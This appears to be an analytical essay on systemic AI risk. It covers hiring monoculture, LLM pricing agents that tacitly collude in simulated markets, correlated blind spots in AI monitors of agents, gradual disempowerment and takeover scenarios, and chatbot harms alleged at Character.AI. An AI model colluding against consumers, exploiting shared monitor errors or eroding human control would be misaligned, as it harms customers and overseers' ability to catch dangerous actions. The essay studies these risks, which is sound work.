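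Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to the example. (Raghavan is also an author of the 2021 theory.) They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Ten employers with the same ranking cannot all hire the person at the top, so they work down the list. Somebody else therefore gains the chance that the woman loses. It is also unclear whether monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole social group, since that depends on what biases the available algorithms have.

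This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it leaves two other problems. The first is that the wrong person may get the job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms would together use information better than a single algorithm of the same quality. They suggest combining many algorithms into one, but doubt that this is practical. The Colombian law results add to that doubt, because combining models that share errors does not remove those errors. The second problem is that the same people may lose out each time. Hedden and Raghavan reply, reasonably, that a decent algorithm would update its rankings as people gain experience, but someone whom every employer rejects has few ways to gain it.

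### Prices that rise without an agreement

Systems can also fail together because each one reacts to the others. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could read the last 100 rounds and leave notes for themselves. They were told to maximise long-run profit, but were not told to cooperate or that the rival was also an AI system, and they could not message each other.

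The agents, which ran on GPT-4, quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. This seems to happen because an agent that cuts its price wins customers for only a round or two. The other agent then tends to cut its own price and keep it down for several rounds, so both earn less. The agents mention the danger of a price war in their notes and leave prices high. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulation partway through and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices.

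A February 2026 repeat of the experiment used GPT-5.2. The agents charged 1.79 on average. A competitive price in this market would be 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Each agent did what its owner had asked, but customers paid more than the competitive price. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem, because a seller without rivals is supposed to find the monopoly price.

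Two identical agents in a simple market are an easy case. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents built mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to care about long-run profit and "impatient" ones to care about immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
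| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of difference between the sellers weakened the effect, and it nearly vanished when there were five sellers. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. These results suggest that the danger is greatest in markets with two or three sellers that have similar aims and information.

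The latest follow-up, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026), tested for collusion in a market where it is difficult, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional pricing algorithms eventually compete prices down almost to cost in such a market. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a price every round and could see the full record of their rival's prices. Prices drifted down towards the competitive level when the agents saw only a summary and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 or 50 rounds. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor would have to examine how a firm has set up its agent, as well as the model and the instructions.

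All of these markets are simulations, and Keppo and colleagues note that firms have used language models for pricing too recently to produce much public data. Older pricing software provides some evidence. Assad and colleagues, whom they cite, found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. If the software simply helped each firm price better, margins should also have risen for firms that adopted it alone.

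*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* uses the term "emergent behaviour" for group behaviour that nobody could deduce by studying each agent separately. Its examples include software agents in an electricity market that all trade in the same direction and make prices more volatile. These examples are scenarios, so they show what could happen but not how often it would.

### One supplier and many customers

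The clearest example of a cascade through one supplier involved security software, not an AI model. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that its customers run deep inside Windows. The update supplied 21 pieces of data where the software expected 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines, many of which needed repair by hand. Hospitals postponed treatment, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

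This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged disproportionately to large organisations that other people depend on. Unlike in the case of the pricing agents, one component was plainly defective. The defect explains why individual computers crashed, but it doesn't explain why airlines, banks and hospitals on several continents stopped work on the same morning. Their own systems had been working properly, and each had reasonably chosen a well-regarded security product.

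An AI supplier could go offline, or it could release a new version of a model that is slightly worse at a task such as reading medical notes or judging loan applications. Customers notice an outage at once, but they may take months to notice a small rise in errors, especially if their competitors' results have changed by the same amount, leaving no normal results for comparison.

### Systemic risk in finance

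Financial regulators have long studied such problems, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* traces their use of the term systemic risk. Kaufman and Scott define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". Schwarcz describes it as an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. European Union law also requires that the disruption have the potential to do serious damage to the wider economy. In this sense, the failure of even a large bank is not systemic if the losses stop with its owners, but a run that starts at a small bank and spreads to others can be.

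AI could prolong a chain of losses by making firms react alike. Suppose that when a share price falls by 1%, traders sell enough to push it down by a further 0.5%, which causes another 0.25%, and so on. The total fall comes to 2%. If more traders use models that respond in the same way, so that each 1% fall causes a further 0.9%, the total is 10%. If each 1% fall causes a further fall of 1% or more, the selling continues until something outside the process interrupts it. Even if each trader is making a sensible decision to limit losses, a small increase in how similarly they behave can make the total fall much larger.

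In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned of dependence on a few suppliers and of markets that move together because firms use similar models and data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and compared this with the shared mistakes that preceded the 2008 crisis.

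There are fewer figures on how far this dependence has gone. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms in the United Kingdom said they used AI, and outside suppliers provided a third of the applications. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named. But firms rated only 16% of their applications as highly important to the business, so the concentration was mostly in uses where a failure would not yet do much damage. The survey is also two years old, which is a long time in this field. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that regulators were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked consistent data.

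### Are these just engineering and competition problems?

Arguably, none of these problems is new. Aircraft designers have long guarded against faults that disable a component and its backup together by building the backup differently. Software companies send an update to a few machines before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike had not done this with the update that failed, and introduced the practice afterwards. Competition authorities have been breaking up cartels for more than a century.

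The engineer is right about the mechanisms, but the usual remedies may work less well here. A backup protects against shared faults only if it is different, and models from rival companies are more alike than their separate ownership suggests. Cartel law generally looks for an agreement between firms, or at least some communication. Fish and colleagues' experiment involved neither, and the instructions that led to the highest prices merely stressed long-run profit. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on correlations across firms. Fixing that would mostly mean giving someone the power and data to supervise shared dependence, an ordinary task that often nobody is assigned to do.

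Few of these failures look catastrophic. The harm from overpricing is limited because sellers gain nothing by charging more than the monopoly price, which is about 31% above the competitive price in Fish and colleagues' market. Monoculture in hiring can be very unjust to the people it excludes, but employers still fill the jobs.

The damage from relying on one supplier has no such ceiling, because it depends on what stops working and for how long. A much worse version of the CrowdStrike outage would interrupt something people cannot do without, such as electricity or payments, and would outlast the available reserves. The affected organisations would also lack staff who could do the work by hand, which becomes more likely as AI replaces those staff and people lose influence over the institutions they used to run. A common supplier is also an attractive target, because an attacker who finds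 a flaw in a model that a thousand companies use may be able to exploit it against all of them.

Shared errors are probably most dangerous where AI systems check one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Suppose a company uses nine models to monitor an AI agent for dangerous actions, and each misses 5% of them. If their errors were independent, all nine would miss the same action in about two cases per trillion. If they were worth only two independent monitors, as the panel of nine judges roughly was, all nine would miss it once in 400 cases. That panel labelled short texts, so the 1-in-400 figure is not an estimate for real monitors. But a company that tested its monitors one at a time would measure a 5% miss rate in both cases,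 and could greatly overestimate its safety.

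## Gradual loss of human influence across the economy

If a company finds that its AI monitors have all missed the same dangerous action, it can switch the agent off and give the work back to its staff, provided it still has staff who can do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if whole societies lost this option. In its scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because AI does each better or more cheaply, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or making a sudden leap in ability.

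The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work, taxes, spending and consent.
2. AI can increasingly supply what people now supply.
3. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people.
4. A loss of influence in the economy, the state or culture makes it harder for people to keep their influence in the other two.
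5. People may therefore lose influence for good, and might eventually be unable to secure even food and shelter.

Kulveit and colleagues would count this outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because institutions need people, which they call implicit alignment. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because an employer wants her work, even if none of them cares about her. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people overlook implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

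Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI may differ because it could also learn the tasks people would move to. People might lose influence without becoming poor. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they live comfortably on dividends or state payments while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

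### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Governments educate children partly because educated adults pay more tax. They have also extended political rights partly because they needed willing workers and soldiers, an argument that Kulveit and colleagues take from the sociologist Charles Tilly.

Suppose a government taxes all income at 40% and could spend £1 billion on schools that would raise wages by 5%. If wages total £60 billion, they rise by £3 billion, the government collects an extra £1.2 billion, and the schools pay for themselves. Suppose AI then doubles the size of the economy but cuts total wages to £20 billion. The same schools now bring in only £0.4 billion in extra tax, so the government loses £0.6 billion by building them, even though it is richer and can afford them more easily.

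The government may build them anyway, since parents vote. But most of its revenue now comes from companies that run AI systems, and these companies can lobby ministers, pay for campaigns and buy newspapers. If they want looser rules on replacing workers, a minister who refuses puts the budget at risk. Looser rules lead employers to replace more workers, wages fall further, and the government depends even more on the AI companies.

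Kulveit and colleagues think that an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the state for their living. The government would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Governments have also been limited by their need for police and soldiers, who may refuse to obey if a government goes too far. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that limit as well.

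In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares this kind of remedy to a shell game. Someone worried about the economy hopes that the state will fix it, and someone worried about the state hopes that culture will. Each hope is reasonable by itself, but the economy, the state and culture are all coming to rely less on people at the same time.

Rentier states, which depend mainly on income such as oil revenue, offer a partial precedent because they tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is one exception, since it was an established democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, so its example cannot show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

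As with the chain of share sales, the total loss from such a loop stays limited if each round is clearly smaller than the one before. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that these loops exist, but they do not estimate their strength.

### Earlier and neighbouring arguments

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow loss of control in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. Kulveit and colleagues quote its warning of "a slow-rolling catastrophe", which could occur as machine learning makes people better at achieving goals they can measure. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the example of governments, which can measure economic output more easily than well-being. A heavily polluting industrial policy might raise output while making nobody better off. Christiano also expected training to produce some systems that try to expand their own influence,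 which could end in a sudden breakdown. The later argument does not require such systems, since each machine may do exactly what its owner wants.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which competing firms adopt software that does a manager's job. Early adopters close deals faster, so the rest have to follow. Largely automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, and eventually this "production web" can run without anyone outside it. The human staff leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are so cheap that regulators, who look for harm to consumers, have no case to bring. By the time people agree that the companies are not acting in their interest, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

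Critch then retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. Critch calls such a sequence a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people take the lead, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Critch therefore doubts that fixing or closing one company would be enough, and wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safer.

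These stories make it easier to see how a disaster could have no single culprit. They are weaker as evidence that such a disaster would happen, because the author chose all the endings and governments fail to keep up in every story.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions wear down economies, governments and public trust until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes the weakened one to collapse. Most writing on AI catastrophe instead assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system with harmful goals, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects.

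Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story about the year 2040. Fake videos have made it hard to agree on facts, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too overwhelmed to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

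The attack in this story is too large to illustrate the point well. Blackouts on three continents might be a catastrophe for a healthy society too, and causing them would take the kind of hacking ability that AISI measures in individual models. A clearer example would be a small shock that a healthy society would survive but the weakened one does not. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic did show how far a disruption can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

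Bales argues that separate harms from AI could make one another worse, a situation known as a polycrisis. For example, together they could exhaust society's capacity to respond. Suppose a government can handle ten emergencies a month. It could cope with seven serious cyberattacks or seven riots started by false rumours, but if all fourteen came in the same month, it would have to neglect four.

Society could also lose capacity in less obvious ways. Inequality may cause unrest. Rich people who can pay for a private hospital have less reason to care when a public one closes, and they hold much of the power to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. Bales sees three ways this could end in existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of control to AI, or an AI takeover that a healthier society could have resisted.

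The paper deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and claims only that the danger is plausible enough to study. Bales acknowledges that interactions can also help. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen while the economy grows and public services improve, perhaps without any visible failure.

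### Whether institutions ever served people

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, disputes the claim that institutions serve people fairly well to begin with. It cites Gilens and Page, who studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lose. It also cites a rise in the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. If people and institutions are already in poor shape, dependence on AI could take hold faster than Kulveit and colleagues expect and be harder to undo.

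The economist Tyler Cowen, responding to the paper on the blog Marginal Revolution, also asked when humans had ever been in control, but he was more optimistic. He argued that any one person is already almost powerless against a society that unites against them, yet societies rarely unite to exploit harmless individuals. He did not see why AI would change this.

Neither point defeats the argument, which requires only that institutions treat people better when they need them than they otherwise would. The American findings may even support it, because if the majority's wishes count for so little, something else must explain why most Americans live as well as they do. One possible explanation is that employers need workers, though another is that rich and ordinary citizens often want the same things. The laws and habits that protect Cowen's lone, harmless individual also protect the workers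 and taxpayers on whom the state depends, and these protections might not last if the state needed none of those people.

### Owners and voters

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn something, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. Companies would still have to please those people, who would remain their customers.

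This would probably leave a small number of people very rich and most others with little power. Davidson takes that danger seriously, but sees it as power concentrating among humans rather than all humans losing it. One remedy in the essay is for the state to give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new government decision every year.

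Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. This dependence matters more once wages are gone, because people who lose their investments can no longer earn the money back by working.

Legal rights can also outlast real control. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected duties for the king from about the 13th century. The king once had much control over the money and now has almost none. Another commenter objected that English kings lost power partly by force. One was executed and another was deposed, and later kings gave up power peacefully with these examples in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

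A similar disagreement arises over voting. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but with politicians relying on AI to recommend and draft laws and explain existing ones. Davidson sees nothing wrong with taking better advice, and suggests that everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests. Kulveit replies by asking whom the government's own systems would serve. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed, while systems that served the president personally would move the country toward dictatorship.

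Culture is the hardest of the three systems to assess. In the past, ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep spreading such ideas because the ideas would not harm the systems. Davidson expects people with money to choose culture that is good for them, and others to copy those who visibly do well. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want. But influence over culture may not require most of the money. One commenter suggests that if people who favour human control paid for just 1% of AI-made content, that content might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and readers could choose whichever they preferred.

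The ownership objection is a good argument against the claim that everybody would lose influence, as long as the owners' AI systems serve them reliably. It gives much less reason to think that people who own nothing would keep their influence, and their position is bad enough to worry about even if owners keep theirs.

### Competition and resistance

Competition gives firms reasons to automate, but it may not be strong enough to make people give up control altogether. Davidson notes that only a few states and companies lead in AI. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and governments can regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind. The most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least say.

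Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out organised opposition. All the feedback they describe makes matters worse, as if people would lose their influence without seriously resisting. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Expectations can also matter as much as events. A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of what AI will do could similarly change politics well before any of it happens.

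This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that it can backfire. For example, a state that protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they can read and say. Jedlička does not show that opposition would succeed, and expects it could cause serious social conflict. The criticism still weakens the case for a steady loss of influence, because opposition may grow as the losses grow, which would change the strength of the loop over time.

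### Whether a faithful assistant would help

Suppose researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, so that AI systems honestly serve their users. A head of government or an AI company's chief executive could then ask where current policy was leading and get a truthful answer from an AI adviser more capable than any human. Davidson finds it hard to see how such leaders would still lose control, because they would know what was coming, badly want to prevent it, and have only a few dozen others to persuade.

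A warning does not always change the best course of action. A faithful assistant at one of the firms that stop hiring trainees might correctly predict the shortage of experts and still be right to advise the firm to hire no trainees, because a single firm's trainees would not prevent the shortage. Assistants might help the firms negotiate an agreement to keep training people, but the firms would still have to settle who pays and check that everyone complies.

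It also matters whom the assistant is loyal to. Kulveit assumes that an institution's AI will serve the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally in charge. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* (2025) makes the related point that developers may be deluding themselves about which "we" their systems will serve.

Davidson also tries to make the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than expected. Customers might prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Companies might stop selling truthful assistants because those assistants would make them look bad, and then believe their own excuses. Two countries might fail to reach an agreement because neither could confirm that the other's AI would keep its promises without inspecting the training data and code, which neither would allow.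 Assistants from rival companies may also miss the same dangers, because their models often make the same mistakes.

Davidson still guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Critch is far more worried, and in a 2024 estimate quoted by Kulveit and colleagues gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Both figures are personal judgements, and they aren't directly comparable because Critch's doesn't assume that alignment is solved. But even people who take the danger seriously disagree widely about its size.

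### Turning back

Davidson argues that society will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and could then use powerful AI to help reverse it. People would also have an enormous incentive to stop it if they were all on course to lose everything. Sudden takeovers and coups leave no time to learn and respond, so it may make sense to work on those first.

People's incentive to act might grow while their ability to act shrinks. Strikes, for example, achieve little once employers no longer need the workers. Wages could also be a misleading warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which AI steadily takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise for some time, then collapse before automation is complete, so a government that relied on them would see good news for years. The model illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast, but it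 shows why people may not respond in time even if the change is slow.

Irreversibility is therefore the weakest step in the argument. It requires that people miss or ignore the signs while they still have influence, and that those who hold power later don't want to share it. Both have happened before, though Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes needed people, and eventually failed if they could not meet basic human needs.

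### How capable the AI has to be

Kulveit and colleagues write about incremental progress, but their full argument requires AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at a competitive price. People keep some bargaining power for as long as employers, armies and tax offices need them. The argument does not require AI to gain this ability quickly or to seek power.

The production web requires even more capable AI, since its companies have to extract materials, build and make repairs without human help. Bales assumes AI that matches or beats people at many tasks, but rules out systems that pursue a goal without limit. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis probably requires the least capable AI, because AI could weaken a society long before it could run one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already argued, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, that AI could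 contribute to existential risk without hypothetical future capabilities.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends partly on the technology-level view. If models never become able to replace most human work, people will remain necessary and the later steps will not follow. Evaluators can track progress towards that point by testing how much of various jobs a model can do. But a capability threshold would be hard to set, because the relevant abilities are ordinary, such as answering customers, drafting contracts and planning deliveries, and no particular level of any of them is dangerous. If one developer withheld a model because it was too good at accounting, customers would switch to rival models, which would leave accountants no better off.

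## Cases that test the distinction

A model that is good at accounting costs no accountant a job until firms adopt it, and competition between firms cannot have this effect until such a model exists. Many harms from AI need both a technology and a setting, so the two views may be describing the same risks and emphasising different causes. Three questions help to tell:

1. Would the harm remain if an equally capable model replaced this one?
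2. Would it remain if every model met its specification, meaning that it did what its developer designed it to do?
3. Would it remain if competitive pressure disappeared?

Each question involves changing only one thing. If the first change removes the harm, someone could prevent it by fixing or withdrawing a particular model. If the second does, better engineering would be enough. If the third does, rules or agreements that relieve the pressure would help. In the trainee example, neither of the first two changes would prevent the shortage of experts, because firms could easily buy other tools and the ones they have already work.

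### A dangerous model released early

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into well-defended networks. The safeguards need another six months of work, but a rival is about to launch a similar model, so the company releases its own now. A criminal gets around the unfinished safeguards and shuts down several hospitals.

An equally capable model with equally unfinished safeguards would have allowed the same attack. A model that met a specification to refuse criminals would have prevented it. Without the rival, the company would probably have finished the safeguards. Either better engineering or weaker competition could therefore have prevented the attack, so it is an example of both kinds of hazard.

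David Krueger's 2023 post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* puts more weight on incentives. Krueger expects companies to release AI recklessly because they do not account properly for the harm to everyone else, and considers this the default for any technology with large externalities unless governments regulate it. The post compares the problem to climate change. Krueger argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Krueger thinks "accident" makes such a disaster sound unforeseeable, while "misuse" suggests that somebody wanted it.

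This argument applies even without a race. Suppose early release carries a 1% chance of £500 billion in damage, an expected cost of £5 billion. Six months of work would remove the danger, but waiting that long would cost the company £1 billion if it has no rival and £10 billion if a rival would take its customers. A company that had to pay for all the damage would wait if it had no rival and release early if it had one. A company that had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, or £0.5 billion on average, would release early in both cases, so ending the race alone would not change its decision.

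Rohin Shah, an author of Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety, replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. To him, "structural" sounded more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but worried that people would conclude that developers only needed to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful. In the hospital example, the company deserves blame, but a more careful company in its place would still have risked losing its customers.

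Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended a narrower distinction, based on whether the people who switched on an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities, wanted it to kill everyone. He finds that newcomers assume they would want this, even after many explanations that the worry is an AGI that might kill everyone when they did not. He also asked whether the dispute was about a word or about how a disaster would happen, and suggested replacing "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who pressed "run" on the AGI code had not specifically intended.

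Krueger objected that this wording still assumes "the AGI code" exists, an assumption that rules out many possible disasters. The assumption is reasonable for the hospital attack, which involves one model from one company, but not for the production web, in which many automated companies trade with one another and rewriting one company's software would change little.

Byrnes thought that a disaster could be neither an accident nor misuse. Suppose two countries each tell an AGI to win a war, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Byrnes would put this in neither category because both systems did what their designers wanted. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended that outcome, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications. The answer to the second question then depends on which specification is used. Both systems met the instruction to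 win, but they would have failed an instruction to win without killing everyone. If a specification could forbid every bad outcome, meeting it would prevent all harm by definition, so the question is informative only about specifications that a developer could write and test.

They also disagreed about what to work on. Byrnes wanted researchers to write a kind of manual for building AGI safely. Krueger answered that people could agree not to build AGI at all, and thought this would be easier to coordinate than a promise to wait until it was safe. Byrnes doubted such an agreement could last forever, so he thought someone would eventually need the manual. It could also identify the most dangerous methods for governments to ban. Byrnes is right that a partial ban requires this knowledge. But if the manual takes six extra months to follow, it is of limited use to a company that believes it cannot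 wait that long.

Krueger may be right that most of the risk is structural, even if most of it is also technical. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. Ending the race would reduce it to 2%, and making models reliably safe would reduce it to 1%. The race then accounts for 80% of the risk and unsafe models for 90%. The shares add up to more than 100% because most of the catastrophes need both causes, so either remedy would prevent them. This overlap is a good reason to doubt, as Clarke and Whittlestone do, that it makes sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

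### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of failures that began on 11 November, when Microsoft's email and workplace services went down. Microsoft traced the problem partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began deploying in the summer. On 13 November a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase. The next day an internal update disrupted Apple's services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network it uses for classified messages.

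The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

The FAA's failure shows that complex systems can break down in this way without AI. The agency's head told Congress that a technician had forced through a router installation on a flawed fibre-optic line in Arkansas (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). This set off a flood of messages that made radar and communications unstable at 17 control centres. The contractor blamed two incompatible types of router, while the router's maker said that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Both could be right, because parts that each work as configured can still fail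 together. None of these explanations involves AI, so the ground stop is not evidence of a systemic hazard from AI.

The NSA's outage is more likely to be connected. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted as expected after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) cites estimates that more than 70% of websites use PHP. The NSA had recommended the patches in October. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption to its network lasted three days.

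PHP's developers saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody then knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the small security team struggled to agree. Work on a fix repeatedly stopped and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the same underlying flaw. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August.

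Replacing one model with an equally capable one would probably not have changed much. Three teams reported the problem within two weeks, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wiz combined with Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). But Calif relied only on generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

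The harm would also remain if every model met its specification. The models found flaws, as the researchers wanted. The defects were in PHP and, apparently, in systems that failed to restart. Finding the flaws may even have prevented worse damage, because an attacker could otherwise have found them first.

Competitive pressure is harder to assess. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that companies reward their technology staff for speed over stability. Goldstein cites a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which 62% of American technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security. The survey suggests that this pressure is common but does not establish that it caused any of the November outages.

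The NSA does not compete for customers, but attackers still forced it to hurry. As a technology chief in Chicago's government and later at a hedge fund, Goldstein used to let other organisations try a patch first, to see whether it broke anything. Attackers began exploiting the PHP flaws within days of the warning, so waiting had become dangerous. Ending commercial competition would not stop the attackers or pay for the maintenance of PHP, which benefits thousands of organisations that can each leave others to pay for it.

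AI can add to this problem simply by finding more flaws. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November. Suppose each fix has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking something important. An organisation that installs 100 fixes has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, while one that installs 1,100 has about a 67% chance. The organisation would suffer more outages even if every fix were worth installing.

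It is less certain that this happened at the NSA. During the outage, Matishak (2026) wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that nobody outside knew whether AI or people had found the vulnerability involved. Clayton linked the outage to the patching that followed October's PHP alert, which covered flaws that AI had helped find. AI is therefore a plausible but indirect cause of one of the outages.

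### Character.AI

Character.AI, which runs a platform where people create and talk to their own chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the filing followed lawsuits from families who alleged that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the platform. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes a wave of claims that the app contributed to mental health problems and suicides among teenagers.

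These are allegations, and causation is hard to establish in such cases. Teenagers may use chatbots more because they are already unhappy, so heavy use and distress could go together even if the chatbots did no harm. But if the families are right, an identifiable product caused harm that built up through long use.

Another equally capable model would probably have caused similar harm with the same characters, young users and reasons to keep talking. In that case, the hazard came from the whole product more than from the model's abilities. A test for dangerous capabilities would probably miss it, because holding a friendly conversation is an ordinary skill.

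The effect of meeting a specification depends on what it covers. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) describes "a safe and engaging experience" as a priority. Safety and engagement could conflict for a lonely teenager if the most engaging reply also discourages them from talking to anyone else. A chatbot could meet an engagement target and still do harm. A specification that covered the user's well-being over several months might prevent this, but the developer would need months of observation to check whether the chatbot met it.

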